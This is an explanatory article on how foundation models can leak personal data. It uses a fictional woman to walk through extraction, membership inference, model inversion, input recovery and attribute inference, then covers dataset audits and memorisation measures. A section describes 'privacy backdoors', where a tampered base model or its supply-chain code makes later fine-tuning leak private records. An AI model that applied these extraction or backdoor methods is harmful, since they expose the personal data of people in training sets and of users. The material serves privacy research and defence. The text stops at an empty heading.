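# Privacy leakage from foundation models trained on mixed data

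## Foundation models and the kinds of privacy leak

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind, and others also take in or generate images. Much of the training data comes from the web, and a good part of it is about people. Privacy leakage from a foundation model means that somebody learns something personal about another individual through the model. The person exposed may have a record in the training data, be a user of the model, or have had no contact with it.

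The term "foundation model" comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Their examples included GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the base for many others. A model adapted from this base inherits its defects. If the base model has stored somebody's telephone number, the products built on it may have the number too.

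### How a model learns from a forum post

Suppose a fictional woman, Hanne Torvik, appears twice in the training data of such a model. A running club's website has a photograph of her with the caption "Hanne Torvik, treasurer, at the spring race". She also posted under a nickname on a forum for people with epilepsy, where she asked whether others felt dizzy on the same drug, complained that she had missed the seven-mountain hike because of it, and left an email address for replies.

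A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine images and text, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{text}) = P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots\times P(w_n\mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

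Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second and so on up to the last, $w_n$, and the upright bar means "given".

To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the computation.

Pre-training is the first, broad round of training. The developer runs text through the model, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. Developers can use so much text because nobody has to label it, since the text itself contains the right answers. The model is trained in this way on every token in Hanne's post, including the pieces of her email address. Most of this training probably teaches the model something general, like English word order, but some of it stores information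 specific to particular records, such as an exact string, in the parameters. This is called memorisation.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A chatbot developer fine-tunes on example conversations, and a hospital might fine-tune on its own letters. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) identifies privacy risks in both the original training and fine-tuning. It adds that the developers of most leading language models do not disclose where their training data came from, which means Hanne has no list to check for her own data.

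The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists, and the lists that pass between layers are called hidden states. Things with related meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so companies also compute embeddings for whole documents or images and use them for search.

### Two designs for images and text

A vision-language model takes both images and text, and there are two main designs. CLIP is the standard example of the contrastive design. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every text, then adjusts the encoders so that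 the N true pairs score high and the other N²−N combinations score low. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion wrong combinations.

The finished model takes an image and a text and returns a score for how well they match. It cannot generate text. Hanne's photograph and its caption would be one true pair among the 400 million, and training on it would move the embedding of the whole picture, including her face, her running kit and the trees behind her, towards the embedding of the caption, which includes her name.

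The generative design produces answers as text and has three parts, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into an embedding. A small network called a projector converts each embedding into the kind that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as if they were all text, and produces the answer token by token. In their system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, so over 99.9 per cent of the parameters are in the language model, which began as a text-only model.

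Lee and colleagues trained only the projector and left the rest of the model fixed, so only the projector's 50 million parameters could retain information about a training photograph. They also point out that developers of most current models update the encoder and the language model together, which means information about a photograph could be stored anywhere in the model.

The two designs are related. LLaVA, an early generative model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used CLIP's image encoder and a single matrix as its projector. More recently, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained its vision encoder with a CLIP-style objective before joining it to the language model. An attack on contrastive encoders may therefore also be relevant to generative models, though it won't necessarily work on them unchanged.

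The training data for these models is heterogeneous, meaning that it varies in source, medium and purpose. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run of roughly two trillion tokens. The material includes captioned images from the web, web pages with images in the text, books, code, video, 3 million PDFs from the web archive Common Crawl and 4 million internal documents. The developers also had another model rewrite the web captions, using the text that originally came with each image. Hanne's name could survive that step and appear in a caption written by the model.

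### The conventional case

By comparison, suppose Hanne's employer trains a face classifier to open a door for staff. The employer collects fifty photographs of each of its 200 employees, labels them with names, and trains a network that takes a photograph and returns 200 scores, one per employee. One organisation chose the data and knows who is in it. The network always scores the same 200 people, including Hanne.

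This model can leak too. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which somebody starts from an arbitrary image and keeps changing it to raise the classifier's score for one person, until a recognisable face appears. The attacker can target Hanne this way because the classifier has a score labelled with her name. A foundation model has no such score, and she is one of a vast number of people in training data that its developer could hardly list. She never dealt with that developer, and the model can output any text.

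### What an attacker can reach

How much an attacker can recover depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. With white-box access, the attacker has the parameters and can read every internal value. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST's definition of white-box access includes knowledge of the training data, which is odd for privacy attacks because that attacker would have nothing left to find. The narrower definition in Zhou and colleagues suits the subject better. Their attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any value would change the result.

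Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between services that return full confidence scores, only the top label, or an embedding. For a language model, the equivalents are token probabilities, text alone, and embeddings. The developer largely decides how much access others get. Publishing the parameters, as Radford and colleagues did with CLIP, gives everyone permanent white-box access.

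### Five kinds of leak

| Kind of leak | What the attacker observes | What the attacker recovers | Whose data it is | What access the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text or images that the model generates | A training record, or part of one, exactly or nearly so | Someone in the training set | Black-box access can be enough |
| Membership inference | How the model responds to a record that the attacker already holds | A verdict on whether that record was in the training data | Someone in the training set | Black-box access, preferably with scores or token probabilities |
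| Model inversion | Scores, labels or internal values for candidate inputs | An approximation of training data, such as a typical face for a name | Someone in the training set | White-box access for the most direct attacks; scores or labels for others |
| Recovery of users' inputs | An embedding, hidden state or gradient computed from the input | The text or image that somebody submitted | A user | Sight of those numbers, and usually the use of the same model or a similar one |
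| Attribute inference | The model's answer about material that the attacker supplies | A personal fact that the material does not state | Often a third party, who need not be in the training set | Black-box access |

All five kinds of leak can affect Hanne. In extraction, a stranger types the opening words of her forum post and the model completes it, including her email address. Completing a passage from its beginning is also a common way to measure memorisation. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) uses "extraction" only for the recovery of exact memorised data, whereas model inversion produces approximations. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that researchers extracted telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individuals, from image generators.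 They also note that current methods recover only a small fraction of the training data. This is somewhat reassuring on average, but much less so for the people whose data is in that fraction. Extraction does not work on CLIP, because CLIP does not generate text or images.

In membership inference, the attacker already has Hanne's post and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. Models usually have lower error on records they were trained on, so an unusually low error on the post is evidence that it was in the training data. Whether the answer hurts her depends on the dataset. Learning that her public post was in a crawl of the whole web reveals almost nothing. But if her clinic had fine-tuned a model on letters to its epilepsy patients, learning that a letter to her was in the training data would reveal her diagnosis. NIST makes the same point with a study of patients who have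 a rare disease. Hanne might also want to run the test herself, to show that a company used her words.

In a model inversion attack on Hanne's photograph, someone who has downloaded CLIP writes out the caption with her name, computes its embedding, and adjusts an image until the two embeddings match. The result might resemble Hanne, or it might show a generic woman at a race. NIST describes inversion as producing representatives of a class, which are similar in meaning to the training images but are not the images themselves. Zhou and colleagues define it more broadly, as recovering training examples or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. Under either definition, a plausible picture does not by itself prove that anything came from her photograph.

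Recovering users' inputs is a separate leak from the exposure of Hanne's two training records. Years later, she types a question about her seizures into a medical search service, which stores the question's embedding, and an outsider obtains the stored numbers. The outsider runs many other texts through the same embedding model, trains a second network to turn embeddings back into text, and applies it to hers. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) uses this method on genetic sequences and calls it model inversion, as the wider literature often does. The same name is used for attacks that recover training data, but deleting Hanne's post from the training data would not protect her question. Inputs can also be recovered from gradients. In some forms of shared training, each participant keeps their data and sends only the gradients computed from it, and Zhou and colleagues list attacks that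 rebuild the data from what was sent.

A user's input can later become training data. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed the terms of the main chatbot providers in September 2025 and found that all of them had moved to collecting consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, with exceptions for some paying customers. If Hanne's question is used in the next round of training, it is also exposed to extraction and membership inference.

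Attribute inference doesn't require the model to have stored anything about Hanne. Suppose somebody pastes her forum post into a chatbot and asks where the writer lives. The post names no city but mentions a hike over seven mountains, and the model answers "Bergen" because the city is known for such a hike. It could do this equally well for a post written yesterday. Definitions of this term vary too. NIST defines attribute inference as recovering a sensitive detail of a training record from partial knowledge of the rest, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, accordingly classifies it as a partial case of inversion. Mireshghallah and Li use the term for deducing facts about a bystander from any material the attacker gives the model. Their wider sense fits foundation models better, because a model makes these deductions from general knowledge and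 could still make them if every record about Hanne were removed from the training set.

### Model theft and data breaches

Model theft is often called "model extraction", which is easily confused with the extraction of training data. The thief sends a service many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that behaves like the original. This harms the company that paid for the model; as *SoK* puts it, the target is the model's confidentiality "rather than an individual's privacy". Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by direction, separating theft, which leads from one model to another, from attacks that lead from a model back to data. They add that theft can help with those attacks, since the thief can inspect the copy's internals. It is less clear how much that endangers Hanne, because a copy built from answers to other questions may behave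 like the original in general but lack the string containing her email address.

In an ordinary data breach, personal data escapes from where it is stored, and no one needs to query a model. An intruder might copy the epilepsy forum's database, or a chatbot company might expose its logs. Mireshghallah and Li include such cases in their catalogue of incidents, among them more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became visible through public links, but they mark the model as not directly involved. The remedies are the usual ones for databases, such as encryption and access control, and changing how the model learns would not have helped. Stored embeddings are a borderline case. Copying them from the search service is a breach, but it harms Hanne mainly because the attacker can use a model to turn them back into her question.

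## Why training on mixed data might expose people differently

The case that foundation models expose people in a way of their own rests on four premises:

1. Web-scale training data contain personal records that nobody checked.
2. A model trained for many tasks keeps more of its input than a model trained for one.
3. An attacker can reach the same fact through several tasks and media.
4. One pre-trained model sits under many products, so a flaw in it, or deliberate tampering, can affect data that other people add later.

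The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Researchers have counted personal records in several web datasets and shown in experiments that a tampered model can leak data added later. They have also found that CLIP is easier to invert than a classifier, but have not explained why. Audits confirm that one person's details often appear in several media. It is plausible that this makes a private individual easier to expose, but there is less evidence for it.

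### Personal records that nobody checked

Many web datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Nobody can read that much, so curators rely on automatic filters. FineWeb-2, a text dataset of about 5 billion documents drawn from Common Crawl, masks email addresses and public IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection). But *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model that uses part of this dataset, warns that names and phone numbers may remain. A filter like this would hide the email address in Hanne's forum post but not her nickname, her drug or her seven-mountain hike.

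The most detailed audit is of DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators assembled from Common Crawl snapshots. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the set, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They ran software that reads text inside images and a tool that flags personal details such as names and card numbers. Many of the flags were wrong, so they checked candidates by eye before counting them. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates.

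The researchers counted CVs strictly. A keyword search found 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 showed a legible CV or cover letter that did not look fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news item that matched at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year. Scaling up from those 168 gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents in the whole dataset. This is a lower bound, since many real people have no public profile to match.

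CommonPool's curators ran a face detector so that the download script could blur faces by default. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and checked the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. They found real human faces in 854 of these, which implies that the full dataset contains 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces are smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, and many would be hard to recognise.

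Newer audits each look for one type of record. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M, another set of captioned web images, for pregnancy ultrasounds. They trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings, removed near-copies from its results and checked the rest by hand. Many of the images were baby-shower invitations or photographs of expectant parents, and few were plain clinical scans. Eighteen images combined a name, a place, a date and a phone number.

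In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) looked for facts that Japanese law treats as sensitive, such as illness, disability or a criminal record, in texts about identifiable people. Two small language models had to agree on a text before a larger one gave the final verdict. This procedure probably missed most cases. One of the small models flagged 72,262 texts by itself, and a manual check of 100 of them found 11 correct. If that rate holds for the rest, there were nearly 8,000 true cases, compared with 1,216 in the final count.

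In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, an open text dataset, for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, using rules that recognise their formats. They checked 1,750 matches by hand and reduced their totals by the error rate.

| Audit | What it searched | What it found | How often, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 12.8 million image-caption pairs | 168 CVs or cover letters matched to a real person | 1 in 76,000 |
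| Hong and colleagues | 100,000 images | 854 with a face that the blurring missed entirely | 1 in 117 |
| Lohanimit and colleagues | 400 million image-caption pairs | 833 distinct pregnancy ultrasounds, 191 of them with a name, place, date or phone number | 1 in 480,000 |
| Minamoto and colleagues | 2.61 million Japanese web texts | 1,216 with sensitive facts about a person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Subramani and colleagues | 383 billion tokens of text | 12.6 million email addresses | 1 per 30,000 tokens |

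Most such records are rare as a share of the data, but the datasets are so large that a small share is still a lot of people. Even at the low rate in the table, the full Japanese corpus of 184 million texts would contain about 86,000 with sensitive facts. An attacker interested in Hanne also doesn't draw records at random. So the premise holds, but as Hong and colleagues point out, personal data in a training set may never come out of the model.

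### How much of its input a model keeps

A model can keep details of an image in its hidden states while processing it, or in its parameters after training. The second premise could be true of the hidden states and false of the parameters, or the reverse.

The door classifier at Hanne's workplace only has to tell 200 faces apart, so it can discard her clothes and whatever is behind her. CLIP has to match a picture with any caption somebody might write, including one about her running kit or the trees behind her, so it cannot discard as much.

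In *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to recover images from the internal values of several networks. They adjusted an image generator's starting point until the target network produced nearly the same values for the generated image as for the hidden original. Reconstructions from CLIP's final output scored 0.50 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. Reconstructions from the eighth of twelve layers in a classifier with a related design scored only 0.02. They conclude that CLIP is "much easier to invert" than a classifier at the same depth.

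They suggest that CLIP retains more because it supports more tasks, but they didn't test this explanation. CLIP had also learned from far more images than the classifier, and the two scores come from different test photographs. A clean test would train the same network twice on the same images, once to name objects and once to match captions. The experiment recovered images that the researchers had just fed in, so it is relevant to a photograph that Hanne submits to a service whose internal values leak. It doesn't show whether CLIP memorized the one from the running club.

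The evidence on training data is weaker. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million captioned images. They used the kind of attack described for Hanne's photograph, which matches an image to a written prompt. The model trained on the most data produced clearly better pictures, and they hypothesise that scale is the reason. However, they judged the pictures by eye, and the datasets differ in content as well as size.

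Better pictures may also just be more convincing generic images. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) states that attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model work markedly less well when the data was diverse. This is consistent with what Kazemi and colleagues saw if broad training helps a model produce generic images but makes its reconstructions of individual training images less distinct. Only attempts to reconstruct CLIP's actual training images can settle the question.

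A common objection says that each record has hardly any weight among billions. Training minimises an average error over all N records:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(x_i;\theta)$ for its error on record $x_i$. Hanne's fifty photographs make up 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 used to train the door classifier. In CLIP's training set, her single image-text pair would have a weight of one in 400 million. By this measure, the conventional door classifier should expose her far more than CLIP.

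A model can memorise text that has only a small weight in the average training error. It can learn to spell "dizzy" from thousands of other posts, but it can reduce its error on an unusual email address only by learning that particular string. Subramani and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took 483 confirmed items of contact data and gave each model up to 80 of the tokens that preceded the item in the original document. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, including nearly 20 per cent of the email addresses and under 5 per cent of the phone numbers.

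Those models are small and old, and their training data had not been filtered for contact details. The average also combines addresses that appear on many pages with addresses that appear once, so it is a poor guide to Hanne's risk. Copies matter because each one gives the same material more weight in training. Hong and colleagues found 20 of their 168 CVs on more than one image-hosting site, and Lohanimit and colleagues removed hundreds of near-copies from their ultrasound data.

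### Several routes to one fact

Details about one person are often spread over several media. In the CommonPool sample, the detection tool flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in 3.3 million texts inside images. Many flags were false, but a curator who cleaned only the captions would still miss many names. Photographs also carry hidden metadata. Hong and colleagues examined a sample of location tags and found that 28.6 per cent gave precise coordinates. About 6 per cent of the images with such coordinates also had a full name in the metadata.

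This makes partial cleaning unreliable. Blurring Hanne's face leaves her name in the caption, and deleting the name leaves whatever is printed on the club's banner. Models that CommonPool's curators trained on the version with blurred faces still predicted people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators thought the models might be using cues from outside the face, but the blurring also missed many faces, which could explain the result too.

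A model may or may not connect what it learns about a person from different media. Kazemi and colleagues found that celebrities' names alone led to recognisable faces, so text gave access to appearances the model had learned from photographs. Experiments on transfer between media test such links more directly by teaching a model a fact in one medium and asking for it in another.

Celebrities are a poor stand-in for Hanne, however. Hong and colleagues searched their sample for a list of well-known people and found about 46,000 of them in 113,000 pairs. That scales to about 2,500 pairs per person in the full dataset, while Hanne has one. The model may be able to link a name to a face only for people who appear very often in its training data.

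A model can also expose an association instead of a record. Kazemi and colleagues produced 100 images from the original CLIP for one actress's name, and a filter for explicit content flagged 94 of them. With a CLIP model trained on a different dataset, it flagged 43. These images could harm her. They probably reflect the kind of page where her name tends to appear, and they aren't evidence that the training data included any explicit photograph of her.

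### One model under many products

In its ordinary form, this risk does not require an attacker. LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion captioned images, was used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. When someone found their own medical records in it and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Removing the images from that website would not have affected copies already downloaded or models already trained on them. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times, so correcting that dataset would have the same limitation.

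Organisations routinely download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it on private data. If someone has tampered with the model, that data can leak. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's parameters so that later fine-tuning would store individual examples in them. They could then read dozens of these examples from the fine-tuned image and text models. Even when they could only query the model, they could tell without error whether a given record had been in the fine-tuning data.

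Suppose Hanne's clinic fine-tunes a tampered base model on its letters to epilepsy patients. The clinic chose the letters and knows exactly who is in them, which was reassuring in the conventional case. The letters are still exposed, because the attacker altered the model before the clinic got it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that earlier attacks required the attacker to slip records into the victim's own dataset, which is difficult when the victim curates it carefully. An attacker who tampers with the base model needs no access to the dataset.

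Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim updates all of the model's parameters and trains it to classify. Many developers now update only a small set of added parameters. *PreCurious* (2024) reports that a specially prepared model can increase leakage even with this type of fine-tuning, which people had considered fairly safe. In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership inference more successful against fine-tuned versions of both CLIP and large language models. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports recovering the fine-tuning examples themselves, with good results even when the attacker did not know how they began.

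*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that altering a model's parameters works poorly for capturing rare random strings, which would include passwords. Its attack therefore hides in the program code that comes with the model. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* also puts its attack outside the parameters, in the training tools, so a clinic that inspected only the parameters would miss both attacks.

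Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training, still holds against a tampered model. But developers often choose a loose limit because they expect real attacks to reveal far less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr's attack revealed nearly as much as the limit allows, so a loose limit leaves the clinic's patients with little protection.

These experiments show that the attack works, not that anyone is using it. Developers can reduce the risk by taking models only from sources with a reputation to lose. A shared base model can also help privacy, because cleaning the data before pre-training protects every product built on that model.

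### Are web data already public?

Leakage would matter less if the training data were already public. Anybody could have read Hanne's forum post, so perhaps a model that repeats it reveals nothing new. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Some people also publish their details on purpose. Hong and colleagues accept that job seekers, for example, may well expect strangers to see their work history.

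People whose personal data is public often did not publish it themselves. The CVs in CommonPool included contact details of referees and the birth dates of applicants' children. A military document with a social security number first appeared on what seems to be its owner's social media account, but CommonPool's copy came from a different website, where the owner could not delete it. Access can also change after data is collected. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the image links in the sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access, but the captions are still in the dataset.

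Lohanimit and colleagues answer the objection with contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and that passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Parents post an ultrasound to tell friends and family about a pregnancy, not to train an image generator. Hanne wrote her post for other people with epilepsy who might know her drug. On this view, whether the new use fits her reason for writing matters more than whether a stranger could have found the post.

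Legal scholars add the idea of practical obscurity, which Hong and colleagues also discuss. Anyone can read an old thread posted under a nickname, but hardly anyone will find it. If a model can produce the thread's contents in answer to a question, Hanne has lost real privacy, even though the post was always public.

I find no precise boundary in the theory.

Search engines also take information out of its original context, and most people have come to accept that, so the norms can change. People who agree about Hanne's post could still reasonably disagree about a CV that its owner put online to find work.

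Privacy laws differ on whether they protect public information. European data protection law has no general exemption for it, and Minamoto and colleagues note that Japan's law also protects information that has already appeared in newspapers or on the internet. California and Oregon do exempt "publicly available" information, but the exemption covers material that people post themselves only if a company has reasonable grounds to believe they lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that an automatic crawler cannot have such grounds for billions of items. This is their interpretation of the statutes, not a court's, and they openly want stricter rules.

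Machine learning developers may also treat web data as "public" in a technical sense, pre-training on it without any privacy protection and applying differential privacy only while fine-tuning on confidential records. One practical reason is that pre-training on web data makes the model good enough to tolerate the noise that differential privacy adds. But the mathematical guarantee then covers only the confidential records, so it would protect the clinic's letter about Hanne's epilepsy but not her own forum post about the same illness. Calling the finished model "private" assumes that the post didn't need protecting.

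## Memorisation and the extraction of training text

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters hold that text, and extraction means getting the model to output it. A model may have memorised a person's email address even if nobody ever extracts it. Extraction proves memorisation if the text is long and unusual enough to rule out chance, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text was not memorised, because the attacker may have used the wrong prompt, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

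Researchers can also see memorisation where there is none. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model that can add will answer a sum correctly whether or not that sum was in its training data. Similarly, a model might complete "seven-mountain" with "hike" because its training data included many other pages about Bergen. Researchers cannot look Hanne up in the parameters as they would in a database, so the usual measures of memorisation all start from the probabilities the model computes.

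### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test is verbatim completion. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part as a prompt and checks whether it generates the rest exactly. Each part is usually 50 tokens long. The software runs in greedy mode, which means that it always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always leads to the same output. For a prompt $a$ and its true continuation $s$:

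$$\text{completion}(a,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if greedy}(a)=s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The extraction rate is the average over many passages. Subramani and colleagues measured a rate of 13.6 per cent for contact details in Pythia.

Greedy mode can hide a lot. If the model's top choice is wrong at a single token, the test counts a failure, even if the right token was a close second. Chatbots also tend to pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a user can always ask again. Probabilistic extraction allows for this. It first computes the chance $p$ that one attempt produces all $k$ tokens of the continuation, and then the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts:

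$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{k}P(s_t\mid a,s_1,\ldots,s_{t-1})$$

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the continuation has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. Then $p=0.9^{50}\approx 0.0052$, or about 0.5 per cent. Setting the second formula equal to one half gives $n=\ln 0.5/\ln(1-p)\approx 134$, so about 135 attempts give an even chance, and about 450 give a 90 per cent chance. Greedy mode would produce the passage on the first attempt, since a token with probability 0.9 is always the top choice.

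Longer passages are much harder to extract. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 100-token passage takes about 26,000 attempts for an even chance of extracting it at least once. An email address might have only eight tokens, which gives a 43 per cent chance on each attempt.

The trouble with short strings is that a model can also hit them by luck. Exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *The Secret Sharer*, deals with this by using planted secrets. The researcher adds a random secret to the training data, such as "my locker code is 4821", and trains the model. The researcher then ranks every possible code by the probability that the model gives it:

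$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible codes and $|R|$ is its size. With 10,000 four-digit codes, a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3 bits. A model that had never seen the code would typically rank it near the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit. The measure can show that the model has stored something about the code even if the model would never output the code. However, it requires a list of all possible secrets, which nobody could write for Hanne's forum post.

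Counterfactual memorisation comes closest to what people mean by the word. It compares models trained with a record to models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}[M(\theta,x)\mid x\in D]-\mathbb{E}[M(\theta,x)\mid x\notin D]$$

$M(\theta,x)$ measures how well a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the record $x$, and each average is over many models trained on different random samples $D$ of the data. Models trained without Hanne's post would still predict "hike" fairly well, so her mention of the hike would score low. They could not predict an unusual email address, so the address would score high if the models trained with her post had learned it.

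This can take hundreds of training runs. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get by with two. They split the data into random halves, train one model on each, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to a sensitive detail:

$$\text{TRA}_t=\log\frac{P_{\text{with}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{without}}(x_t)}$$

$x_t$ is one token of the detail, and both models are given the tokens before it. $P_{\text{with}}$ comes from the model trained on the half containing the record, and $P_{\text{without}}$ from the other model. Anything both models learn cancels out. TRA stands for target reference advantage. The score for a whole detail is the average over its tokens.

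### Duplication, model size and prompt length

Researchers studying a finished model cannot easily tell whether it memorised a sentence because the sentence was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, therefore trained their own models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly chose whether to insert each biography, book passage or other item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that they could measure the effect of repetition by itself.

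In these experiments, memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the training set. A model memorised a password that appeared once in a small dataset better than the same password appearing once in a large one. This partly supports the objection that a single record has little influence among billions. Models could also forget sensitive text from early in training if it did not appear again. The models were trained on far less text than a commercial model, which may be trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the direction of the effect is reassuring for people whose data appears once.

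Larger models generally memorise more. The smallest Pythia model that Subramani and colleagues tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.3 per cent of the email addresses exactly, while the model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 19.6 per cent. The model with 6.9 billion reproduced no more than that, and phone numbers showed no clear trend with model size. Halfway through training, the largest model repeated contact details about as closely as it did at the end.

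Longer prompts also make extraction easier. With only 10 tokens of preceding text, the largest model's outputs still had an average similarity of 0.34 to the true details, where 1 is an exact match. This score overstates the leakage, because a model can produce a common ending such as "@gmail.com" without having memorised the address.

Long prompts are an odd model of an attack on Hanne, because a stranger who can type the 80 tokens before her email address has probably seen the page that contains it. A test with such prompts is realistic if the page has since disappeared, or if the attacker has a copy with the address removed. Otherwise, the test is better evidence of what the model stores than of what a stranger could learn.

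### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues estimated how much information a language model can store by training small ones on random sequences. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times\log_2 2048=704$ bits of information. After training, the researchers computed how many bits they needed to encode each sequence with the model's help, and counted the reduction from 704 as the amount the model had memorised.

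The total amount of memorised data rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not hold memorised data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that one such model was trained on around 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it can contain only a small fraction of its training data.

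Other estimates differ by a factor of four or more.

| Source | Bits per parameter | What the model had to store |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | about 3.6 | random token sequences |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | about 2 | synthetic facts |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | about 0.8 | random labels |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | at least 2.0 in one model | random token sequences |

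*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews the estimates from Morris and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li, and settles on a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained its much lower figure from its own family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, the small sets of parameters that developers add for fine-tuning. Its figures are lower bounds because training was short and the method does not count partly learned sequences. For several models, the largest dataset produced a measurement of zero even though the adapter had clearly learned something about the data. Such results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from how people measure and train rather than from the models.

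None of these figures rules out a model memorising Hanne's email address. Suppose that the address contains 40 bits that a model could not guess. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing it would take the capacity of about 11 parameters out of billions. Capacity limits how many people's details a model can hold, but does not determine whose details it holds.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after removing every duplicate sequence. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the successful "extractions" were good guesses. This is strong evidence that a model trained on plenty of deduplicated text does not memorise the average passage. However, it could still memorise a handful of unusual email addresses, which would hardly change the overall completion rate.

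### Extracting books

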